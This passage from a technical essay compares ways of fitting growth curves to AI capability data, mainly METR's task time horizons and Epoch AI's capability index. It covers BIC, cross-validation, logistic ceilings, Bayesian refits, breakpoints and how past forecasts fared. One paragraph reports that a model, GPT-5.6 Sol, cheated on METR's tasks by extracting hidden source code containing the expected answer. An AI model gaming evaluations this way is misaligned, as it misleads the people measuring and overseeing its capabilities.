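It is also easy to choose a curve that is too simple. In the earlier example, the best-fitting exponential typically misses the double exponential by only 0.22 doublings over the first two years, or about 17% of the horizon. If individual models scatter around the trend by half a doubling, then with 15 evenly spaced models the chance that BIC favors the double exponential is only slightly better than even. Yet the fitted exponential reaches a horizon of 250,000 hours in month 51, a year later than the true curve.

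The number of points in the formula should be the number of independent measurements. If someone turned 15 releases into 1,000 daily values, an extra parameter would need to cut the error by only 0.7% to pass BIC, although the data would contain no new information. Neighboring points can also have errors in the same direction, as when several models share a strength that the tests happen to emphasize. Nagy and colleagues accounted for this by letting the errors of nearby years be correlated.

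Five of their six data series went back to the nineteenth century, covering far more time than the data AI researchers have. They fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case, and could rule out the exponential in all six series. They then compared a hyperbola, a double exponential and two exponentials joined at a break. By BIC, the joined exponentials did better than the hyperbola in five series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. These differences were too small to support a ranking, so even with a century of data they could tell that growth had sped up but not which kind of curve it followed.

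### Tests on data the curve has not seen

AIC and BIC use the same data for fitting and scoring. Cross-validation holds some of the data back. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst removes one point, fits the curve to the rest and scores how well it predicts the missing point, then repeats this for every point. Bayesian statisticians often score the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the missing value, and add these up:

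leave-one-out score = Σ log p(missing point | all other points)

The score measures how well a curve predicts data points left out of the fit, and higher is better. It is a good check against overfitting, which happens when a flexible curve follows the noise in its data. It is a weaker test of a forecast, because almost every left-out point lies between two others, and a curve that predicts those points well can still be wrong about what comes after the last one.

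Expanding-window cross-validation is closer to real forecasting. The analyst fits the curve to the first few points, predicts everything after them, then adds one more point and repeats. Epoch AI started each curve with at least four or five points and measured errors for the next release and over the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance, which kept it from choosing a period for its results. It then dropped single observations, or blocks of 10% in the daily data, to see whether a different curve would perform best. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best performers, alongside the winner. Epoch AI describes this technique as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

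Growth curves are hard to tell apart over six months. In the earlier example, the horizon after six months is 2.8 hours on the exponential, 3.1 hours on the double exponential and 2.9 hours on the hyperbola. A six-month test therefore mainly measures how well a curve matches the current pace. Longer tests would provide more evidence about acceleration, but seven years of data allow only a few, and their windows overlap so much that a single surprising model affects nearly all of them.

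### Priors and averaging over curves

When the data do not settle which curve is right, a forecaster's conclusion depends heavily on their prior, the probability they gave each curve before looking at the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one curve predicted the data than the other, averaged over the parameter values each allows. If the data favor a hyperbola over an exponential by 2 to 1, someone who started at 4 to 1 for the exponential still favors it by 2 to 1, while someone who started at 4 to 1 for the hyperbola now favors it by 8 to 1. Jonas Moss refitted METR's data with Bayesian methods in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and concluded that the choice of curve depends mainly on the prior in this case.

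Priors are often hidden in the choice of which curves to try. The LessWrong post found that the hyperbola's error kept falling as its exponent q rose to 40. The post nevertheless limited q to 3, a loosely argued prior based partly on exponents in comparable physical systems, which are usually close to 1.

Instead of choosing one curve, a forecaster can use model averaging, which gives each curve a weight. A common choice is the Akaike weight, which is proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between a curve's AIC and the lowest AIC. If the exponential has the lowest AIC, the double exponential's is 1 point higher and the hyperbola's is 2 points higher, their weights are about 51%, 31% and 19%.

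The forecaster still has to decide what to average. In the earlier example, these three curves reach 250,000 hours in months 72, 39 and 34. The weighted average is month 55, when none of the curves reaches the threshold. Averaging the horizons is worse, because the hyperbola becomes infinite in month 40 and makes the average infinite too. It is more informative to report the dates separately, as about even odds of passing the threshold before month 40 or around month 72. A full forecast would also spread out each date to reflect parameter uncertainty. For someone who has to plan for either outcome, the gap between the two dates matters more than their average.

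### Why early data say little about a ceiling

A logistic curve obeys the equation

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K)

where K is the ceiling. The factor in brackets slows the growth, and it is close to 1 as long as x is small compared with K. In the earlier example, the horizon reached about 8 hours after a year. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the growth rate at that point would be 0.8% below its starting value. With a ceiling of 100,000 hours, it would be 0.008% below. Nobody can measure the growth rate of AI capabilities that precisely, so the early data fix k and leave K almost free.

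In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show that the problem can persist even with perfect data. If the slowing factor stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, every curve in the family is a pure exponential up to that point, and no number of noise-free measurements taken before it could tell the curves apart. The logistic equation avoids this problem only by assuming that growth slows in a particular way from the start, so if fitting it to such measurements produces a definite ceiling, that ceiling comes from the assumption.

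Before the true inflection point, these fits also tend to err in a predictable direction, placing the inflection near the date of the latest data and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, at least when growth slows in proportion to the level reached or faster. A paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, with a peak in late October. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times as high. Forecasters of "peak oil" have made similar errors for decades, even though the amount of oil in the ground is finite.

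Outside knowledge helps in estimating where a curve will level off. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and took five noisy points from before the inflection, the last at about 27% of the ceiling. Over 500 runs, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This test was easier than forecasting AI, because they assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the right answer, and AI forecasters have no such range to start from.

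*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) likewise concludes that nobody can calculate the turning point of an epidemic with certainty before it arrives. *Position* (Ge and colleagues) puts the inflection point in METR's data in the past, while METR's own S-shaped fit had put it far in the future.

### Why singularity dates are loose

The date at which a hyperbola goes to infinity has the same weakness. If the next doubling takes d months and each doubling takes a fraction s less time than the one before, the singularity is d/s months away. The current pace gives a fairly good estimate of d, but s, the rate at which doubling times shrink, is much harder to measure. In the earlier example, d was 4 months and s was 10%, so the singularity was at month 40. If s could be 5 percentage points higher or lower, the range is month 27 to month 80. If s could be 10 points higher or lower,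 the range starts at month 20 and has no upper limit, because at s = 0 the curve is an ordinary exponential.

The exponent q determines s, since each doubling of C/(t* − t)^q takes 2^(−1/q) times as long as the last. The LessWrong post gave a singularity date for each of five exponents, and its dates spread out as this arithmetic would suggest:

| Exponent q | Cut in doubling time at each doubling | Time to singularity if the next doubling takes 4 months | Date in the LessWrong post |
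|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 months | November 2025 |
| 2 | 29% | 14 months | May 2026 |
| 3 | 21% | 19 months | November 2026 |
| 4 | 16% | 25 months | May 2027 |
| 5 | 13% | 31 months | December 2027 |
| 40 | 1.7% | 19 years | none given |

The first three dates have passed, and METR's horizons were still finite in November 2026. The table also shows why the error kept falling up to q = 40. As q grows, the singularity moves into the distant future and the hyperbola approaches an exponential, so the fit improved as it got closer to the curve that the post had rejected.

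More data do not necessarily solve this problem. Nagy and colleagues calculated singularity dates for their six information technologies and judged the uncertainties "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". Such a fit can support the weaker claim that doubling times have been shrinking.

### Hindcasts of other technologies

Researchers can test a forecasting method by hindcasting, which means fitting a curve to the data available in some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this for the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each.

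"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tested six candidate laws for how the costs of technologies fall. Under the generalized form of Moore's law, costs fall exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, they fall as a power of the total number of units produced so far. Goddard's law uses annual production instead. The other three are a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a combination of Wright and Goddard, and the economist William Nordhaus's combination of Wright and Moore.

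Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind because production of most technologies also grew roughly exponentially. If time and cumulative production both predict the same steady fall in cost, it is impossible to tell from the data which one drives it. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their forecasts would diverge only if production suddenly sped up or slowed down, in which case Wright's law predicts that costs would fall faster or slower too. Forecasters who extend AI trends by calendar year face the same ambiguity, because spending on computation has grown exponentially over the same years.

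The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws. So for short-range forecasts of cost, knowing whether a technology was erratic was more useful than knowing which of these laws to use.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how quickly forecasts go wrong. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a steady amount plus a random surprise, and the surprises add up. A forecast of this kind starts from the latest value, whereas a fitted trend line treats the latest departure from the trend as temporary. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m years of changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm is roughly

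K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly surprise. (A further factor, (m − 1)/(m − 3), matters only when m is small.) The first term comes from future surprises and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate of progress. The second comes from having estimated that rate from limited data, and it overtakes the first once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. With five years of data, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for a forecast ten years ahead. With 16 years of data, the ten-year figure falls to about 16.

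Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 improving technologies, each based on five yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicted, but squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted because surprises tended to persist into the following year. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that progress was slightly slower than forecast. They remained useful on average even though some of the trends changed slope. Using more years of data also reduced the errors, so the older data had not become misleading.

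This is fairly good news for anyone who extends an exponential by a few years. It does not directly apply to AI capabilities, because the hindcasts concern costs, and Farmer and Lafond removed technologies that had shown no significant improvement. The formula also assumes exponential growth, so the error it describes does not include uncertainty about which curve is right.

### Whether good fit has predicted good forecasts

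In the 2013 hindcasts, Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's combined model from the ranking because its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent, although it had fitted past data well. The combination of Wright and Goddard forecast worse at long range than Wright's law alone, and the researchers attributed this to overfitting from its extra parameter. In 1998, the forecasters Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known growth curves and found that measures of fit were a poor guide to which curve had produced the data.

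In a larger comparison, fit to past data was an imperfect but useful guide to forecast accuracy. Makridakis and colleagues, in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, tested ten ways of preparing data for a neural network on 1,045 time series. The version that fitted the past best had an average forecast error of 9.56%, while one that fitted slightly less well had the lowest error, 7.96%. Still, the four versions with the best fit had an average error of 8.5%, against 9.7% for the other six. These forecasts covered only the next observation, which gives a wrong curve little time to diverge from the data.

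Fit can therefore rule out a plainly wrong curve, but it has been a poor guide to which of the curves that fit about equally well will forecast best. The hindcasts do not settle that choice for AI, because they did not include a double exponential or a hyperbola. Nagy and colleagues showed in 2011 that information technology had improved faster than exponentially over a century, but they warned that these fits to past data might not predict future performance. Most of the successful forecasts used exponentials or closely related curves, over periods of up to 20 years, and the curves that imply the fastest takeoffs have no comparable record.

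## Curves fitted to task time horizons

Forecasters have fitted exponentials, steeper curves and S-curves to METR's time horizons. Most of these fits date from 2025 or early 2026, so some of the forecasts can already be checked against later measurements.

### METR's two-stage fit

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper of March 2025, arrives at a doubling time in two stages. METR first fits the logistic curve described earlier to each model's successes and failures, which gives that model's 50% horizon, h. Some tasks come in families of similar problems, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. It then plots the horizons against release dates and fits a straight line by least squares:

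log(h) = α + β·(release date)

With natural logarithms, the doubling time is 0.693/β. The frontier models in the paper run from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes in April 2025. Their horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. (The first version of the paper came out before o3. Ord quotes its figure, 212 days.)

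METR calculates the confidence interval by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and repeating the analysis each time. An unusually easy sample lengthens every model's horizon, which raises the fitted line but hardly changes its slope. METR is therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

In long forecasts, an error in the slope matters more than an error in the current horizon. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, the figure METR uses in this example, reaching 167 hours would take 4.8 years. If METR had overestimated o1's horizon by a factor of two, it would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years longer. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer.

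METR's central estimate of when AI would reach a 167-hour time horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval covers only noise in the data. METR attributed most of its uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to the differences between its tasks and ordinary work.

### The curves METR decided against

METR's exponential fit explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. METR also tried a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, and both fitted badly.

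An appendix gives reasons for not using more flexible curves. A double exponential contains the exponential as a limiting case, and the ceiling of a logistic can only be guessed until growth slows. Models with random growth that can grow to infinity tend to give very wide ranges. METR had only 12 frontier models, and a two-parameter curve already fitted them well, so it expected extra parameters to cause overfitting.

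That is a sound reason to report the exponential, but it does not rule out a double exponential. The horizons rose by nearly 12 doublings, and over that range a curve that explains 96% of the variation can still miss a typical model by about 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6. Scatter of that size could obscure a considerable bend in the trend. METR also found that o3 lay further above the line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and suggested that the trend might have been faster since 2024.

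### Faster estimates for recent models

METR's paper already reported several shorter doubling times. Leaving out the shortest tasks and the models from before 2023 gave 172 days, and using only models from 2024 gave 143 days. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate software benchmark, the doubling time was about 70 days. METR thinks this estimate is too short, because annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take people, which made the weaker models look worse than they were. METR had little confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because it was based on seven frontier models.

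Later estimates mostly confirmed the faster pace. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its tasks with a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated doubling time for the whole period barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The last two estimates cover the same years, so much of the difference between them probably comes from the change of tasks.

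*METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after that update, calculated that horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from threefold a year before. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 3.6 and 7.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

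The last column of the table shows how much these estimates affect when the horizon would reach 167 hours, starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025.

| Source | Models covered | Doubling time | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | 2019–2025 | 207 days | December 2028 |
| Same paper, without the shortest tasks | 2023–2025 | 172 days | May 2028 |
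| Same paper | 2024 | 143 days | November 2027 |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019 onward | 196.5 days | October 2028 |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 onward | 131 days | August 2027 |
| Kinniment and colleagues | recent models | about 3.6 months | March 2027 |

Every row assumes exponential growth, yet the dates differ by up to 21 months. The date in the last row is probably too early. That row implies a horizon of about 72 hours by November 2026, while the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. Starting from 27 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a date of September 2027.

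A doubling time that depends on the starting year suggests that one exponential does not describe the whole series. Epoch AI links the faster pace to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The horizon figures cover only tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

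### Moss's Bayesian refit

METR's first stage treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, and its second stage treats each model's horizon as an exact number. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (early 2026), Jonas Moss reanalyzed the individual test results without either assumption.

Moss estimated all the parameters together with an item response model, the type of model behind the ECI. Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time people need, plus a random amount, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The AI model's ability depends on its release date through one of four curves. A linear rise in ability corresponds to an exponential rise in the horizon. A quadratic makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially, and a power law can make it grow faster or slower than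 exponentially. The fourth curve levels off at a ceiling.

All four fitted about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted chances of success matched actual results almost equally closely. Their forecasts differed, however, as shown in the table, which gives the average date for two horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Ability curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | Time between |
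|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) | 46 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) | 25 months |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) | 29 months |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

The quadratic and the power law bring the first date forward by 8 to 10 months and shorten the time between the two dates by 17 to 21 months. These curves, fitted to real results, show the same pattern as the example with round numbers. The quadratic is one of the milder superexponential curves and has no singularity.

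Moss also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity. The data barely changed the prior distribution for the singularity date, so any such date estimated from these data mostly reflects the starting assumption.

The data counted against some curves. The power law allowed for slower-than-exponential growth, but the fit did not support it. Under the linear curve, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human task times as exact.

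### METR's replies to Moss

Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that METR's data go back to 2019, while Moss had used only the newer dataset. Kwa guessed that the linear curve and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the four scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other, although the longer series had a visible kink that no smooth curve followed well.

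Moss thought METR had overstated 80% horizons about tenfold. A model that solves 80% of one-hour tasks of average difficulty will solve fewer than 80% of all one-hour tasks, because the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. Moss assumed that METR's figure referred to tasks of average difficulty. Kwa answered that METR fits its logistic curve to all the tasks at each length, so the curve already reflects the mix of difficulties. Moss accepted that the description of METR's method had been wrong, but still doubted that METR's figure measured success on the full mix.

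For the newest model in the data, Moss's method gave a horizon of about 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for all tasks, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, also counting all tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's model treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

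Moss's two definitions thus differ by a factor of 22, but the choice between them does not affect takeoff speed under exponential growth. In Moss's linear fit for 80% success, counting all tasks delays the one-month horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. The 125-year horizon is delayed by the same 20 months, so the time between the two horizons stays at 46 months.

### An S-curve with its inflection in the past

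*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, makes the case for a plateau. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models by release date, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper. They offered the curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

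The fit minimized the squared error in the raw horizons instead of in their logarithms, which lets the longest horizons dominate. Ten of the 15 models came out before 2025 and had horizons of about 40 minutes or less, so the position of the inflection depends almost entirely on the five models from 2025. Those five came out within nine months, which is not much longer than one doubling time on METR's long-run trend. Over that short a period, an exponential, a straight line and the middle of a logistic look much alike.

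The paper then compares several curves by their squared error on raw horizons. The error is 27 for the logistic and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so the comparison has the same flaw as the LessWrong post on hyperbolas. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

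The ranking is weak evidence about shape, because the scores depend heavily on how each curve was fitted and not just on whether it levels off. They also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which can reproduce METR's curve if one of its terms shrinks to zero. Its error is 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. If they had fitted it by minimizing the error they used for scoring, its error could not have been higher than METR's.

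### The two-component model and the theorem

Ge and colleagues also explain why growth might look exponential and then stop. They split the horizon of a model released on date d into a base component b and a reasoning component r:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

For models without reasoning training, r is zero. In the main version, both components follow logistic curves, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. Larger models and more data improved the base component until it leveled off, and reasoning, introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, then produced further growth. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens.

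A theorem in the paper describes the general case, in which k technologies multiply together. Each follows the same logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with inflection points spaced α apart, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Before x = 0, each factor grows roughly like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx), an ordinary exponential. Each time x passes another multiple of α, one factor levels off and the growth rate falls by about 1. During this middle phase the product is approximately

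f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

After the last inflection point, at x = kα, the product stays between one quarter and 1.

Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as continued exponential growth with a shrinking base, so its doubling time lengthens. With four technologies, the doubling time rises from 0.17 units of x to 0.23, 0.35 and 0.69 before growth ends. On a logarithmic plot, the curve bends downward well before the plateau. METR's data have instead bent upward, with shorter doubling times since 2023. The fitted two-component model can match this pattern because its reasoning component can grow faster than its base component, whereas the theorem gives every technology the same speed.

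The plateau also depends on the number of technologies being fixed. Adding one more factor to the product delays the plateau by α, and a steady supply of new technologies would delay it indefinitely. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model plateaus by construction unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge how likely that is.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

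All of these fits rely on the same measurements, which become less reliable as models approach the longest tasks in the suite. In a March 2026 note, METR counted about 230 tasks, the shortest taking one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, the assumed shape of the success curve largely determines where it crosses 50%.

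In an experiment described in the March note, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted slope shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. An earlier METR note describes a related weakness. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, and better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

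Other reasonable curves reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The selection of tasks mattered about as much. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. The statistician who replied to Moss recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings. The longest entries in a noisy list are usually overestimates, so METR's longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than their labels. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back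 to no noise. This lowered the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

These corrections affect the newest models most, so they change estimates of recent growth more than estimates of the long-run trend. Suppose that only Opus 4.6's horizon changes, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The average doubling time since GPT-4, released in March 2023, rises only from 4.6 months to 5.1. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The doubling time between those two models rises from 1.9 months to 3.8. A correction of this size could easily remove an apparent acceleration over the last few releases.

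*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), an independent check, also found that the slope was robust. It carried uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

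The check could not test for one bias that would change the slope. If METR's stronger engineers tended to attempt the harder tasks, they would have finished sooner than a typical engineer, making long tasks look shorter than they are. Recent horizons would then be underestimated relative to older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve to estimate how difficulty rises with human time for 26 AI models, and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, near the start of this flat stretch, and o1 had passed the 30-minute end by December 2024. Some of the growth in that period may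 thus reflect the uneven time scale more than improvement in the models, which would make the continued fast growth afterward more impressive.

Cheating by models is a newer difficulty in measuring time horizons. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

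### How the forecasts have done

The measurements from 2026 come from more than one suite. In February, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on Time Horizon 1.1. It later measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) explains that METR leaves models above that level out of its trend fit. This rule excludes unreliable numbers, but it also removes the models that would best distinguish an exponential from a steeper curve. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new suite with much longer tasks. That figure should not be fitted to the same curve as the 12 hours from February, because doing so would give a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's own estimate.

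The table compares the forecasts with these measurements. Its first two rows extend METR's exponentials from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024.

| Forecast | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days | 2.7 hours | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 143 days | 5 hours | 21 hours |
| Ge and colleagues' single logistic | under 4.6 hours | under 4.6 hours |
| Cotra in January 2026, for the end of the year | – | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
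| Measured by METR | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The logistic did worst. Its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which falls in June 2025. METR measured time horizons of 1 hour 50 minutes for o3, before that date, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, after it. Even the higher value gives a ceiling of less than 4.6 hours. Opus 4.6 was well above that, and so was the bottom of its confidence interval. Opus 4.5 had already passed the ceiling before the paper appeared, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Ge and colleagues did not include it. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* cites Opus 4.5's confidence interval as a reason for caution. It ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so that model alone could not have refuted the curve.

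The paper's two-component model is harder to score because the paper states no ceiling in hours. The model followed METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, when the horizon, counting from GPT-5, would be roughly 7 hours. In the model, reasoning was then about halfway to its own ceiling. If the base component had nearly leveled off, the total could not do much more than double, to about 14 hours. Opus 4.6 nearly reached 14 hours in February, and the 27 hours in November is about twice as high. The new tasks might account for part of that gap, but there is no sign of the plateau.

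METR's seven-month exponential also underpredicted time horizons by about two doublings on both dates. The 143-day exponential came much closer by November, although METR had given it little weight because it was fitted to so few models. This result supports extrapolating from recent data rather than the full record since 2019, but it doesn't show whether the trend sped up once in 2024 or has been accelerating smoothly.

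Cotra's January forecast looks better now than it did in March, when she replaced it with a guess of over 100 hours by the end of the year. The 27 hours that METR measured in November is close to her original median and far below the revised guess. (The range in the table runs from her 20th to her 80th percentile.)

However, her revised guess was about tasks like those in the old suite, and she doubted METR could create enough long ones to test it. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, a 27-hour time horizon on the new suite might correspond to a considerably longer one on the old suite.

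## Breaks in the trend and what they do to forecasts

METR's estimated doubling time gets shorter the later the fit begins. Progress may have been speeding up all along, or the trend may have a break, a date when its slope or level changed. In that case, progress would have been steady before the break and steady but faster after it. Both explanations fit past data about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

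### Estimating a breakpoint

A piecewise-linear trend consists of straight lines joined end to end. With one break, at date τ, its equation is

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until τ, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. If y is the logarithm of a time horizon, each line represents exponential growth in that horizon, with its own doubling time.

For any fixed break date τ, least squares gives the other three parameters directly, so analysts try many dates and keep the one with the smallest squared error. They then check, often with BIC, whether the broken line fits enough better than a single straight line to justify two extra parameters. With 15 data points, BIC requires it to cut the squared error by about 30%. Random scatter can meet this threshold more easily than the figure suggests, because analysts choose the best fit from many possible dates.

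The best-fitting date for a break often fits only slightly better than other dates, so estimates vary. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts a break in the ECI in April 2024, after which the best scores rose 90% faster. It puts a break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, with a 40% speed-up. A commenter who extended Moss's model of METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times got a break in early 2024 instead. A comment on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that the break could be as late as mid-2024.

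The size of the break is even less certain than its date. In the commenter's refit, the slope rose nearly eightfold, from 0.41 to 3.14, whereas Epoch AI estimated a 40% increase for the same benchmark. In a comparison with a single straight line, the broken line received 64% of the model weight, which depends on how well each model predicts data left out of the fit. The commenter called this a lean toward the broken line rather than a clear win, because the two fitted almost equally well.

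Epoch AI links the break in the ECI to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the break. A jump in scores could explain the five-month gap. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models have since advanced by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If scores jumped by about 3 points in September 2024 and then rose at the faster rate, the old and new trend lines would cross in April 2024. A broken line that allows no jump bends where the two lines cross, so the estimated date is too early.

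### Why two lines and one curve look alike

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterward. It warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Suppose these rates were exactly right and the data covered two years on each side of the break. The table compares this broken line with the quadratic that fits it best. Scores are relative to the level at the break.

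| Years from the break | Broken line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −16 | −15.1 |
| −1 | −8 | −8.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 15 | 14.5 |
| 2 (end of the data) | 30 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 45 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 60 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 75 | 99.8 |

The two curves are never more than 1.3 points apart during the four years of data, and the typical gap is half a point. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, o1-mini, is 5 points wide, so the scores are too noisy to tell the curves apart. Three years after the data end, the curves are 25 points apart. At 5 points per doubling, that gap is five doublings of the time horizon, or a factor of about 30.

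The broken line predicts 15 points a year for as long as the current trend lasts, which corresponds to a constant doubling time of 4 months. The quadratic is already rising by 18 points a year when the data end and by 28 three years later, so its doubling time falls from 3.3 months to 2.1. Both fits therefore imply that progress has sped up, but only the quadratic implies that it will keep accelerating.

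### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

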